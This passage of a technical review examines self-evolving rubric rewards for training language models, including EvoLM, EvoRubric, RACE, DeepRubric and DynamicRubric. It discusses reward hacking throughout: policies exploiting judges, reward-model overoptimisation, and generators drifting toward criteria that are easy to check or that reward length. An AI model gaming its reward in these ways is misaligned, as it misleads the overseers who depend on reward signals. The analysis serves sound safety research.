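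Scores on the official HealthBench rubrics rose even though the generator's reward did not include those rubrics, which is hard to reconcile with strong drift. In a smaller comparison, human raters liked the answers overall but more often found the GPT-4.1-trained policy's answers more complete. The advantage over the strongest fixed or frozen alternative also shrank, from 3.1 points with an 8-billion-parameter policy to 2.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

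### Where EvoLM gained and lost

EvoLM has the broadest set of benchmarks. Li and colleagues report an average of 69.3 over 12 tests, against 67.5 when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the criteria and 66.7 when GPT-4.1 did. Training the rubric generator first and the policy afterwards gave 68.3, so alternating between the two helped somewhat.

EvoLM's advantage over both prompted generators came entirely from two programming tests. On HumanEval+, EvoLM scored 86.2, compared with 73.7 for Qwen3-8B's criteria and 58.7 for GPT-4.1's. Without the two tests, EvoLM's average is very slightly below that of Qwen3-8B's criteria and level with that of GPT-4.1's. Programming problems suit self-written rubrics because a criterion can state exactly what a correct program must do.

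AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended answers, is the only one of the 12 tests that resembles report writing. EvoLM scored 42.2 on it, compared with 45.9 for Qwen3-8B's criteria and 45.5 for GPT-4.1's. Training the generator therefore seems to have hurt performance on tasks without an exact answer. It may have done so because the generator learned to prefer criteria that a small judge can check easily, since only checkable criteria reliably widened the gap between two answers. However, this is a single result, and EvoLM still beat most of the other rubric methods on AlpacaEval.

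The instruction-following scores in this comparison also need careful interpretation. EvoLM scored 37.7 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints such as word limits. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* attributes such low scores to the standard procedure, which grades the model's preliminary reasoning along with its answer. A reproduction of EvoLM scored 77.6 when only the final answer was graded.

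In the ablation, Li and colleagues scored 69.3 when they trained only on pairs of earlier and later answers, which matches EvoLM's headline result on every benchmark. Mixing all three kinds of pair, which the paper's text describes as the default, gave 67.8, only 0.3 points above the untrained generator. EvoLM's best result therefore depends on the assumption that the policy's later answers are better than its earlier ones. That assumption did not visibly lower the average score over 500 policy updates.

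But the average score may not reveal harm. In one variant without a reward for correct formatting, the share of rubrics in a valid format fell to 23%, yet the policy still averaged 69.5. In another, the policy averaged 67.9 even though the judge had only 0.6 billion parameters and chose the best answer on a separate benchmark about 22% of the time, no better than guessing among four. Li and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the self-evolving process works under many settings. It could equally mean that scores on these benchmarks barely depend on rubric quality, in which case the benchmarks would also fail to detect moderate drift.

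The researchers also tested the rubrics more directly in two other runs, freezing the trained generator and using it to train two other models. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2 with EvoLM's rubrics and 64.4 with GPT-4.1's, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9 and 45.7. If the rubrics had mainly described the original policy's habits, they should have been less useful to a model from another family. Open-ended writing was again the exception, as Llama scored 18.4 on AlpacaEval with EvoLM's rubrics and 22.6 with GPT-4.1's.

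The other test used pairs of reports by DR Tulu. GPT-4.1 ranked the reports in each pair with expert-written rubrics, and Qwen3-1.7B ranked them with generated rubrics. A random ranking would agree with the ranking from the experts' rubrics half of the time.

| Who wrote the rubrics | Agreement on HealthBench | Agreement on ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| EvoLM's trained generator | 58.4% | 59.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 57.2% |
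| GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 51.0% |

Training increased the generator's agreement with the experts, whereas drift would have reduced it. Agreement was still low, partly because the judge was small. GPT-4.1's rubrics did little better than chance, probably because a judge with 1.7 billion parameters couldn't apply them rather than because GPT-4.1 lacks medical knowledge. On ResearchQA pairs with a clearer difference in quality, agreement was 68.7% for EvoLM and 65.3% for GPT-4.1. The researchers tested only one version of the trained generator, so agreement could have peaked earlier and then declined unnoticed.

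### When the reward stops being informative

Benchmark scores are necessary because training reward is an unreliable way to choose between training methods. Shao and colleagues found that reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run, but when they compared different runs, the models with the highest training reward weren't always the best on benchmarks.

The researchers suggest two causes. The policy may learn preferences specific to the training judge, which is ordinary reward hacking, or the benchmarks may test for things that the training rubrics leave out, which is close to a blind spot. Their data don't separate the two, but having a different judge apply the training rubrics could. If the mismatch disappeared, the original judge would be the cause, and if it remained, the criteria would be the more likely cause.

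A reward also provides no information about which answers are better when all of the policy's answers to a question receive the same score. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* repeated EvoLM's training and found that this happened for 32% of questions at step 200, between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. An evolving generator therefore doesn't guarantee that criteria will keep separating the answers, even when the generator's own reward depends on separating them.

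The same work introduces RACE (distinct from RARE), which trains the generator only when too many groups have reached uniformly high scores. It focuses that training on questions where the answers differed but the rubric failed to separate them. Late in training, the share of groups with identical scores stayed between 22% and 25%. RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 for GPT-4.1's criteria.

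Restoring the signal evidently helps, but a stronger signal can still favor the worse answer. RACE uses the old rubric's scores to decide which of two answers is better, and a fixed rule breaks ties. The generator can thus learn to justify a preference that began as an arbitrary choice. The eight benchmarks probably would not reveal this, because all of them have checkable answers. They do not include AlpacaEval, where EvoLM's performance had declined.

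### Does outside supervision impose a ceiling?

Li and colleagues argue that a model should learn to supervise itself because "every external reward source imposes a ceiling". Human judges can't reliably supervise abilities that exceed their own. Automatic checks work only where a correct answer exists, and rewards from commercial models make a developer dependent on another company. Fixed criteria, whoever wrote them, can't adjust to the new kinds of answer a policy learns to produce, but a model's own ability to evaluate can grow with the model.

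Their strongest evidence concerns fixed criteria. They trained one policy with Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that gives each answer a single score. This model chose the better answer in 86.4% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics with the small judge. Yet the policy trained with it averaged 59.7 on the 12 tests, almost ten points below EvoLM. The researchers attribute this to overoptimisation, in which a policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is evidently a poor predictor of how reliable a reward will remain during training.

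But this shows the value of an adaptive reward, which doesn't require self-supervision. DR Tulu's criteria also change during training, and they come from a separate model that reads retrieved documents. In all four comparisons in SERPO's experiments, outside supervision raised scores on the training benchmark more than self-supervision did. Outside supervision transferred less well to other benchmarks, which supports Li and colleagues' case, but the difference averaged only 1.5 points.

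The claim about human judgement remains untested, because the policies in these experiments are well below the level of the experts who would supervise them. Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants, and it recovered fewer of the experts' facts than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro with search. Experts and stronger models can still point out errors and omissions that a model at that level would miss.

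Self-supervision may also limit how far a model can improve. A generator can turn knowledge the model already has into explicit criteria, which may explain much of the improvement in EvoLM and EvoRubric. Once the policy uses that knowledge consistently, further progress requires new information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their frozen judge also limits how complex the criteria can become. Unlike EvoLM, a research agent can get around both limits by searching for facts missing from both the policy and the generator.

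### Small models, short runs and model judges

The runs have covered only a small part of the conditions in which drift might appear.

| Method | Policy size (parameters) | Policy updates | How the benchmarks were graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 8 billion | 4,000 | Mainly by language models, with human-written or human-checked rubrics |
| SERPO on HealthBench | 4 and 9 billion | About 310; one run of about 470 | By GPT-5.1 with official rubrics |
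| EvoLM | 8 billion | 500 | Known answers or automatic checks on 11 of 12 tests |
| RACE | 8 billion | 500 | Known answers or automatic checks |
| EvoRubric | 8 and 14 billion | About 190 | By Claude Sonnet 4.6 with official criteria |

Larger policies could be more or less prone to drift. A stronger model has more knowledge and can write better criteria, but it may also be better at finding answers that a judge overrates. The difference between the two EvoRubric models is too small to settle this, and the experiments don't include any policy near the size of the leading commercial systems.

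Exposure depends on how often a run repeats questions as well as on the number of updates. At 64 questions per update, EvoLM could have used only about 32,000 of its 271,000 training questions, so few would have come up more than once, and errors in one question's rubric had little chance to build up. DR Tulu, SERPO and EvoRubric returned to the same questions between 4 and 45 times, which makes them better tests of accumulated criteria. Of these three, only DR Tulu's run had both many updates and many repeats, and it also had the most outside information.

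In benchmarks with model judges, the official rubrics come from outside the training loop, but the model that applies them may still share preferences with the training judge. A confident tone or a familiar layout could then raise both the training score and the benchmark score. Guan and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a grader from another model family. Multiple-choice tests avoid it altogether, but they can't show whether a report is complete.

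Confirming the smaller differences also requires repeated training runs. Guan and colleagues trained each version of their policy three times, and EvoRubric's 8-billion-parameter results had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times, which measures variation in the answers and grading but not in training. With this much variation, single runs could easily differ by the 1.3 points that separate DR Tulu's two generators.

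## What inspection of the rubrics has found

A benchmark average can stay level while the rubric criteria deteriorate, as happened in the EvoLM run where most rubrics lost their valid format. Reading the criteria is a more direct check. Guan and colleagues had people do this for EvoRubric throughout training, and Li and colleagues counted patterns in the wording of EvoLM's rubrics.

### Twenty medical questions over four passes

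Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics independently examined the evolved criteria in EvoRubric's memory, which holds up to ten per question. They reviewed the same 20 randomly chosen questions after each of four passes over the training data. The annotators decided by majority vote whether each criterion was valid, meaning free of the faults that EvoRubric's screening model checks for. Guan and colleagues also report "effective diversity", the share of stored criteria that are valid, absent from the base rubric and different in meaning from one another.

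| | 8B, first pass | 8B, fourth pass | 14B, first pass | 14B, fourth pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria in memory | 185 | 157 | 167 | 139 |
| Distinct, valid and new | 165 (89.2%) | 118 (75.2%) | 153 (91.6%) | 106 (76.3%) |
| Valid, but repeating another | 18 (9.7%) | 31 (19.7%) | 12 (7.2%) | 27 (19.4%) |
| Invalid | 2 (1.1%) | 8 (5.1%) | 2 (1.2%) | 6 (4.3%) |

(The third row is what remains after subtracting the second and fourth from the total.)

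Repetition accounts for 10 of the 14 points of diversity lost at 8 billion parameters, and 12 of the 15 lost at 14 billion. EvoRubric's rules allow this repetition because the screening model compares a proposed criterion only with the base rubric, and the memory rejects a new entry only if its wording exactly matches an existing one. Two criteria can therefore require the same storage limit in different words. If one of four equally weighted requirements appears twice, its share of the positive weight rises from 25% to 40%.

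The scoring also gives the generator an incentive to repeat itself. The generator is instructed to return an empty list when the existing rubric already covers the answers, but an empty list gets no credit for validity or for agreement with the other rubric sets. A paraphrase of the existing rubric can get credit for both if it still separates the answers.

The final memory for the 8-billion-parameter model held about six distinct new requirements per question, down from about eight after the first pass. These supplemented base rubrics that average about six criteria. The requirements were still far from collapsing into a few generic demands.

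### Drift or a shortage of new distinctions

The simplest explanation for the decline is that the generator had less left to find. The annotators counted only the criteria in memory at the end of each pass, so a requirement that the policy had learned to meet every time would drop out of the count. The shrinking memory is consistent with this. At 8 billion parameters, it held 199 of a possible 200 criteria after the second pass and 157 after the fourth, so by then it was losing criteria faster than it gained them.

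A shortage of distinctions doesn't so easily explain why invalid criteria rose from two to eight while the total fell, but it could be an indirect cause. Once the important differences between answers are gone, a generator rewarded for separating the answers may turn to doubtful differences. In that case, the shortage would start the drift, and both explanations would be right.

Someone has to read the answers as well as the criteria to tell whether the rubric generator is at fault or has run out of material. A clinician could take eight answers from the last pass and list the differences that matter to a patient. If there were many and the rubric had missed them, the generator would be at fault, but if there were hardly any, it had run out of material.

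RACE, the method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, automates a crude version of this test. When a group of answers gets nearly identical scores, it measures how many of their three-word sequences are unique and how far apart they are in a numerical representation of meaning. If both measures are low, it treats the answers as alike. Otherwise, it attributes the similar scores to the rubric. This can reveal differences that the rubric misses, but not omissions that all the answers share.

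Repetition among criteria does not grow in every system. When the same researchers repeated EvoLM's training, they had Gemini 3.5 Flash look for rubrics in which meeting one criterion largely implied meeting another. It flagged 28% of rubrics at step 200 and between 16% and 23% at the four later checkpoints. EvoLM writes each rubric afresh from the question, so there is no stored rubric in which paraphrases can accumulate.

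*RARE* tested whether a particular revision helps by taking a policy just before the first accepted change to a rubric shared by many video-script tasks, then training one copy with the old rubric and another with the new one. The copy trained with the new rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after 20. First revisions are the most likely to help, because the obvious distinctions are still available, so the same test late in a run would provide more evidence about drift.

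### What the screening model kept out

Guan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy without the screening model. In that run, the share of invalid criteria in memory rose from 12.1% after the first pass to 24.2% after the second, 33.1% after the third and 39.1% after the fourth. The annotators sorted the faults in the final memories as follows.

| Fault | 8B with screening (157 criteria) | 14B with screening (139) | 8B without screening (192) |
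|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with medical facts or guidelines | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| Duplicates a base criterion | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Demands an irrelevant style or format | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Rewards length for its own sake | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Impossible to check | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All invalid criteria | 8 (5.1%) | 6 (4.3%) | 75 (39.1%) |

This is the clearest evidence that a rubric loop can drift. Style and length demands made up about a tenth of the unscreened memory, and factual conflicts almost a sixth. Without screening, the policy scored 47.81 on LLMEval-Med, compared with 53.75 with screening and 49.25 before any reinforcement learning. On HealthBench it scored only two points below the screened version and well above the untrained model, so checking HealthBench alone would have suggested that training was going well.

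The screening model was a frozen copy of the initial policy, so it had no more medical knowledge than the policy started with, yet it removed most of the faults. The initial model could therefore recognise many of the bad criteria as bad, but the generator had learned to write them because they separated answers or matched the other rubric sets. Factual conflicts were the largest category of fault that the screening model missed at both sizes, and it may share some of those errors.

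Screening filters the criteria and also supplies part of the generator's reward. The experiment removed both functions together, so their separate effects are unclear. Most of the benefit may have come from training the generator to write valid criteria.

The screening model agreed with the annotators 78.5% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 81.2% at 14 billion. Because so few invalid criteria remained in memory, many of the disagreements may be cases where the model rejected a criterion that the annotators considered valid. A small model might reject an accurate but unfamiliar requirement, such as an unusual storage limit, which would create a blind spot.

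### How people judged the final answers

The same three annotators judged final answers to 50 medical questions without knowing which policy had written them. They compared the 8-billion-parameter EvoRubric model with policies trained on criteria from either a frozen Qwen3-8B or GPT-4.1. Two annotators had to agree for a verdict, and a three-way split counted as a tie. The figures are the percentages of questions that EvoRubric won, tied and lost.

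| Quality | Against the frozen Qwen3-8B generator | Against the GPT-4.1 generator |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 20 / 52 / 28 | 36 / 18 / 46 |
| Factual correctness | 40 / 22 / 38 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Conciseness | 54 / 36 / 10 | 68 / 18 / 14 |
| Relevance | 58 / 30 / 12 | 62 / 26 / 12 |
| Safety | 16 / 76 / 8 | 16 / 68 / 16 |
| Overall | 42 / 30 / 28 | 48 / 14 / 38 |

EvoRubric's clear advantages were in conciseness and relevance. People did not find its answers more accurate, and they more often preferred the other policy's answers for completeness. A rubric drawn from differences between answers might produce this pattern, because padding is easier to see in a comparison than missing advice.

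The evidence for worse completeness is weak, though. Against the GPT-4.1 version, EvoRubric won 18 questions and lost 23, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than half the time if the two were equally complete. The evidence for an overall preference is no stronger, at 24 wins to 19. Only the differences in conciseness and relevance are too large to attribute to chance. A small loss of completeness could also simply result from shorter answers having room for fewer points.

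In the comparison with the Qwen3-8B version, half the completeness verdicts were ties, which could mean that both answers were complete or that both lacked the same things.

Guan and colleagues also compared the rubrics themselves, holding the answers fixed. For 100 questions, the model that graded their benchmarks chose EvoRubric's criteria over the frozen generator's in 72% of cases. It judged them on professionalism, detail and the ability to separate answers, so the result shows that training improved the drafting but provides little evidence about coverage or truth.

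### Criteria that state the expected answer

In EvoLM, the wording of the rubrics changed in a way that suits a weak judge. Li and colleagues compared rubrics for 100 questions and used text patterns to sort the criteria.

| | Untrained Qwen3-8B | EvoLM, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria per rubric | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Average length in characters | 57 | 112 |
| Criteria that contain a specific value | 6.9% | 19.3% |
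| Criteria that are only a short label | 21.9% | 0.3% |
| Average weight of the heaviest criterion | 0.34 | 0.64 |

The share of criteria with a specific value (a number, formula or exact string) nearly tripled. The number of such criteria per hundred rubrics rose less, from about 35 to 58, because each rubric had fewer criteria. Some of these values come straight from the question, such as a demand for exactly three paragraphs, and carry little risk of error. Values that the generator has to work out or remember are more likely to be wrong.

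One published example asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, including one for calculating the maximum area correctly, which the judge can apply only by solving the problem. The trained generator gave a weight of 0.8 to a single criterion stating that the area is 144. Even EvoLM's small judge can easily check whether an answer gives 144.

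The same design also makes the generator's mistakes more harmful. If the generator had written 140 instead of 144, an answer of 140 with plausible working could score 1, while a correct answer could score at most 0.2. With the vaguer rubric, a judge able to do the sum would still have rewarded 144. One rubric grades all eight answers to a question, so the stated value works like the label in majority voting, except that it comes from a single attempt. If none of the eight answers is 140, the error mostly removes the signal. It does more harm when the policy often makes the same mistake, which is likely, because the same model writes the rubric.

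Li and colleagues do not report how many of the stated values were correct, and matching text patterns cannot establish this. EvoLM's benchmark scores roughly indicate where errors would be common. The policy answers about 95% of the school mathematics problems correctly but only 31% of the questions on PopQA, a test of obscure facts. Values in mathematics rubrics are therefore probably right most of the time, but a generator with the same knowledge as the policy would often be wrong about the kind of detail that research reports depend on. Researchers could measure the error rate directly by generating rubrics for questions with known answers and checking each value.

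Both the generator's instructions and the training reward for separating answers contributed to the change. For questions with short answers, the main instructions suggest a heavily weighted "dealbreaker" criterion of the form "the answer is equivalent to XXX". With different instructions that lacked this suggestion, only 7.3% of criteria contained a specific value after 1,000 steps. The suggestion was not enough by itself, because the share was still 6.9% at step 100 of the main run.

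The decline in short labels was less consistent in the repeat run in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. Short labels made up 9% of criteria at step 200, 4% at step 400 and 12% at step 1,000, so the steady improvement that Li and colleagues describe may depend on details of the run.

Li and colleagues raise one possible sign of drift. Their rubrics identified the better answer in an outside benchmark 48.4% of the time when separate models wrote the answers and the rubrics, and 46.0% of the time when one model did both. They suggest a "mild self-evaluation bias", in which a shared model writes criteria that its own answers meet. However, the two policies had the same average score, and changing how often training switched between the two jobs moved the rubrics' accuracy by up to four points. The bias is plausible, but a difference of 2.4 points is weak evidence for it.

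### How much a spot check can show

Suppose a share $q$ of criteria are faulty. A reviewer who reads $n$ independently chosen criteria and recognises every fault in them has a $1-(1-q)^n$ chance of finding at least one.

| Share of criteria with a fault | Criteria to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A reviewer who reads 59 criteria and finds no faults can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all the criteria are faulty, but not that none are. Reviewers also miss faults, and one who recognises only 70% of them would need to read 85 criteria to be equally confident.

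Estimating how often criteria are invalid requires reading more of them than finding that some are. EvoRubric's final memory had 8 invalid criteria among 157, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.6% to 9.7% for the invalid rate. The first pass had 2 among 185, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.9%. The intervals overlap, so the rise at 8 billion parameters is not firmly established, although the 14-billion-parameter model shows a similar rise. The increase without screening is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

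These intervals assume that faults occur independently, but faults in rubrics probably cluster. A generator that makes an error about insulin may write several bad criteria for the same question. With about eight criteria per question and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 157 criteria would carry as much information as about 93 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 2.1% to 11.6%. In the extreme case, all eight faults would belong to one question, and the annotators would have found one bad question in 20, which is compatible with a true rate of bad questions anywhere from 1% to 24%.

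A sample of 20 questions has a 36% chance of missing a problem that affects 5% of questions, however carefully the annotators read. Reading a few criteria from many questions is therefore better than reading all the criteria from a few questions.

Counting invalid criteria can also understate their effect on the score. In the rectangle rubric, an error in the heaviest of the three criteria would affect 80% of the score, while an error in the lightest would affect 5%. Auditors could report the invalid criteria's share of the total weight as well as their number.

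### Omissions need a separate list

Guan and colleagues found that 94.9% of the final criteria from the 8-billion-parameter model were valid, but that rate doesn't measure how many requirements the rubrics miss. Recall does, because it is the share of an independently written list of requirements that a rubric covers.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is a request for a 500-word article in three titled sections, with set numbers of anecdotes, quotes and scenarios. At step 100, the word count had a weight of 0.1 in the rubric. By step 1,000, the rubric had three detailed criteria about the sections and their contents, and none mentioned 500 words. Li and colleagues present the later rubric as keeping all the specificity of earlier versions. Each criterion looks sound in isolation, so a reader would notice the omission only by comparing the rubric with the question, which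 in this case lists the requirements. A small judge can't count words reliably, so the word count may have done little to separate answers, and the generator may have dropped it for that reason.

Most research questions don't list their requirements, so experts have to supply them. *RubricBench* (2026) compared rubrics written by language models with rubrics written by people. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, with the advantage of starting from general criteria that people had chosen. In one example, the user asked for code that would handle all cases, which was impossible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this. The model's rubric checked for details such as particular libraries, so a misleading answer passed and an honest one with working code failed.

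*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar gap in medicine. Models captured the general intent of a question but did not reproduce the detailed clinical criteria that people had written, and examples of human rubrics helped only modestly. Both comparisons suggest that a self-written rubric may lack much of what experts want even before the first training update, but neither measures drift, because the models wrote these rubrics without any training loop.

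Wang and colleagues set out an audit procedure for SERPO that covers deleted and rejected criteria as well as active ones, and checks the accepted ones against the official rubric. For medical questions, it includes a specific check on contraindications and on when to seek urgent care. The procedure is qualitative, so it produces examples and not rates, but it could reveal a requirement that the generator wrote and the selection rule removed. A requirement that the generator never wrote would appear only in the official rubric, which may itself be incomplete. Having two experts write lists of requirements separately would give some idea of how much each tends to miss.

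## Experiments that add or remove an external anchor

An independent list of requirements can reveal omissions after training, but researchers have also tried to prevent them by adding an external anchor to the reward, such as retrieved documents, reference answers, rankings or human-written rubrics. In several experiments, they also trained without the anchor to measure its effect, which was usually only a point or two, though in a few cases it was larger.

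### Searching before writing the criteria

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of retrieved evidence when the criteria don't evolve. They started from an intermediate version of their agent, which averaged 54.7 over four benchmarks, and trained it for 500 steps with each of three fixed rewards. The average ended at 54.8 with a single general prompt that scored every answer, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote for each question from memory, and 56.7 with criteria that a model wrote after a web search for the question, like DR Tulu's persistent criteria.

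Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *DEEPRUBRIC* and got the opposite order. They trained an agent of the same size for 75 steps and tested it on three of the four benchmarks, omitting HealthBench, which the table shows separately.

| Source of the fixed criteria | DR Tulu agent, three shared benchmarks | DR Tulu agent, HealthBench | DeepRubric agent, three shared benchmarks |
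|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 60.5 | 37.5 | 60.8 |
| One general prompt | 61.0 | 36.0 | – |
| A model's memory | 62.5 | 34.8 | 64.8 |
| One search with the question | 63.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
| An evidence tree | – | – | 67.1 |

On the shared benchmarks, searching before writing the criteria raised scores by half a point in Shao and colleagues' DR Tulu experiment and lowered them by 1.5 points in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Most of DR Tulu's advantage from search came from HealthBench, where the agent trained on criteria from memory lost 2.7 points and the one trained on search-based criteria barely changed. If DR Tulu's runs vary as much as EvoRubric's did on HealthBench, the 3.1-point gap between the two agents is about three times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, so it is probably real. The gap is also a side effect of the training,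 because all the training questions in this experiment were about scientific literature.

Search did not guarantee progress either. All three of Shao and colleagues' runs ended below the starting score on ResearchQA, and nearly all the improvement came from ScholarQA-CS2.

A single search may hurt because its results cover only the part of the question that matches best, and a generator that must tie its criteria to those passages can turn incidental details into requirements. Without a search, the model at least writes criteria for the whole question. Neither group tested this, but it would explain why Zhu and colleagues got better results by searching more thoroughly.

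Shao and colleagues also removed a second use of retrieved evidence, the citation reward. They split one training run into two branches, one with this reward and one without, and the two performed about equally well. In the main run, they used the citation reward for only the first 650 steps.

### Evidence trees

DeepRubric gathers evidence before it writes the research question. The system picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, and a language model repeatedly divides it into narrower questions, to a maximum depth of three. The system runs a search for each new question and keeps the question only if the search finds documents that help answer it. The resulting tree has about 55 questions. The model then works upwards from the narrowest ones to write a research question and a rubric of about seven criteria. About 58% of the criteria require a specific fact and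 come with supporting documents, and the rest concern reasoning or comparison.

A tree about insulin storage might branch into temperature, travel and damaged insulin, and damaged insulin might branch into freezing. Frozen insulin would then get its own search, even if no report mentioned it. This directly remedies blind spots because the criteria don't depend on the policy's answers.

The rubrics then stay fixed throughout training. After 140 steps, the agent averaged 68.3 on the three benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for DR Tulu after 1,900 steps and 69.8 for DR Tulu's final version. An agent can therefore score close to DR Tulu without any criteria from its own rollouts. But further training on the same 9,000 questions did not raise the scores and sometimes lowered them, and the agent reached 69.4 only when the researchers doubled the number of questions. DR Tulu kept improving over many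 passes through its questions, which suggests that an agent learns more from each question when the criteria evolve.

Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the tree, but two features of the comparison favour the tree. The training questions came from the trees, so the tree criteria were bound to fit them. GPT-5.1 also checked every question and rubric, revising 91.5% and discarding 7.9%. Without this revision, the average was 65.6, only 0.8 points above criteria from memory. An open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did almost as well as GPT-5.1 as the reviser, with an average of 67.0.

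The researchers also tested directly whether the rubrics could detect false statements. They took 750 reports by the trained agent and changed three to five facts in each, such as a name or a date. Tree rubrics scored the original above the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs, and search-based rubrics did so in 86.8%. The comparison favors tree rubrics because the agent had learned to write reports that meet their criteria, so those criteria were more likely to cover the altered facts. Still, this is one of the few experiments that test an anchor against a specific form of drift, here drift in errors.

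An evidence tree is limited by its sources. Zhu and colleagues warn that Wikipedia and research papers may not be enough for clinical or legal questions, and that questions built from a collection of documents may differ from the ones people ask.

### Reference answers

A reference answer is an exemplary answer supplied with the question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads the question and the reference answer, then writes criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. A response that omits an essential point is invalid, and pitfall criteria cover common mistakes and omissions. If the reference says to discard frozen insulin, the rubric can require that advice before any rollout contains it.

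The quality of the reference limits the quality of the rubric. The model is instructed to treat the reference as ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive" and to use it only as guidance, so it can add requirements from its own knowledge and doesn't demand a copy of the reference. But the rubric will still omit anything missing from both the reference and the model's knowledge. Some of DR Tulu's persistent criteria are already reference-based, because Shao and colleagues borrowed them from this work.

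*Compute as Teacher* (2025) produces a reference without any outside source. The current policy writes several answers in parallel, and the system combines them into one "pseudo-reference". For open-ended questions, the model then writes its own rubric for scoring each answer against that reference.

Combining answers can produce something better than any one of them. Suppose a good report needs five facts, and each appears independently in half of the policy's reports. A single report has a 3% chance of containing all five, while eight reports together have a 98% chance. But if none of the eight mentions a fact, the combined answer can include it only if the model writing that answer adds it from its own knowledge. Combining answers also doesn't show which of two conflicting storage times is right. A pseudo-reference therefore summarizes what the policy knows better than a single answer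 does, but it isn't an external anchor.

### Answer keys

An answer key provides less information than a written reference, but it is harder to dispute. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses answer keys to select criteria for a model's mathematical reasoning. In its method, RLCER, one policy solves each problem several times and also writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant explorations. A criterion counts only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer. The policy earns a reward for the share of its criteria that pass.

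This solves the problem that a criterion can separate attempts without favoring the correct ones. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct. A criterion met by three correct attempts and one wrong attempt has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness and passes, while its opposite has a correlation of −0.5 and fails. Some irrelevant criteria still pass when groups are small. If four of the eight attempts share a habit unrelated to correctness, a criterion for that habit passes in 24% of cases. These chance passes should differ from problem to problem and largely cancel out, unlike a preference that the generator applies everywhere.

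With eight billion parameters, the model averaged 1.3 points more over seven tests than one trained only on correct answers; with four billion, the difference was 0.9 points. When Sheng and colleagues stopped rewarding the policy for writing criteria that pass, the answer key no longer influenced how it wrote them. The correlation between the criteria and correctness then stayed flat instead of rising, and the criteria became increasingly easy for the policy to meet.

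In another run, they rewarded the model only for meeting its criteria, not for correct answers, and accuracy still improved. They conclude that the criteria are reliable even without a reward for the outcome. But by the paper's formulas, only criteria that pass the correctness test count towards the reward, so the criteria were apparently still selected using the answer key.

RLCER can't address blind spots because it drops any criterion that every attempt fails. It also needs a correct answer for each question, which a research report doesn't have. Sheng and colleagues did not train on open-ended tasks.

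### Ranked responses

Rankings can provide a direction without an answer key, as they do in DynamicRubric. If $S_i$ is the score that the generator's rubric gives to the $i$-th of the seven ranked responses, the generator's anchor reward is

$$R_{\text{anchor}}=\sum_{i<j}\frac{\log\sigma(S_i-S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A pair contributes more when the better response scores higher. The comparison of first and second place has a weight of 1, and that of sixth and seventh only 1/32, so the reward mostly depends on recognising the best responses. Reversing every verdict would lower this reward.

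*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reports how accurately the generator's rubrics picked the better response on six benchmarks, after training with each part of the reward.

| Generator's training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Anchor only | 52.7 |
| Separation only | 56.9 |
| Both | 58.1 |

Adding the anchor to the separation reward gained only 1.2 points, and more than half of that came from one benchmark. Separation alone did surprisingly well for a reward with no direction, probably because the generator had already learned in earlier training which differences count as merits and mainly had to learn to look for differences.

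The scoring also favours generators that separate responses. On one benchmark with two responses to choose from, the untrained generator scored 36.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so a tie apparently counts as a failure. Even breaking ties at random would turn about half of those failures into successes, so a generator can score higher just by producing fewer ties. The experiment tested only the generators and trained no policy without the anchor, so it can't show whether the anchor would have prevented drift over a long run.

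This kind of anchor affects only criteria that separate the ranked responses. A criterion about frozen insulin earns no reward if none of the seven responses mentions it. The generator can also learn to reward tables if the higher-ranked responses tend to have them.

DynamicRubric is also the only one of these methods with a large commercial deployment. The Chinese company Tencent used it to train the model that writes AI answers in WeChat Search, which receives tens of millions of requests a day. In a test against the previous model, search volume, time spent and positive user behaviour all rose by statistically significant amounts, but Tencent kept the figures confidential. The researchers also refresh the ranked responses so that the direction of the reward follows changing objectives.

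User behaviour is an independent measure, but it is less suitable for detecting drift. People may spend more time on an answer because it is useful or because it is long, and they can't notice advice that an answer leaves out. The researchers do not compare refreshed rankings with old ones, so the value of refreshing is plausible but unmeasured.

### Human-written rubrics

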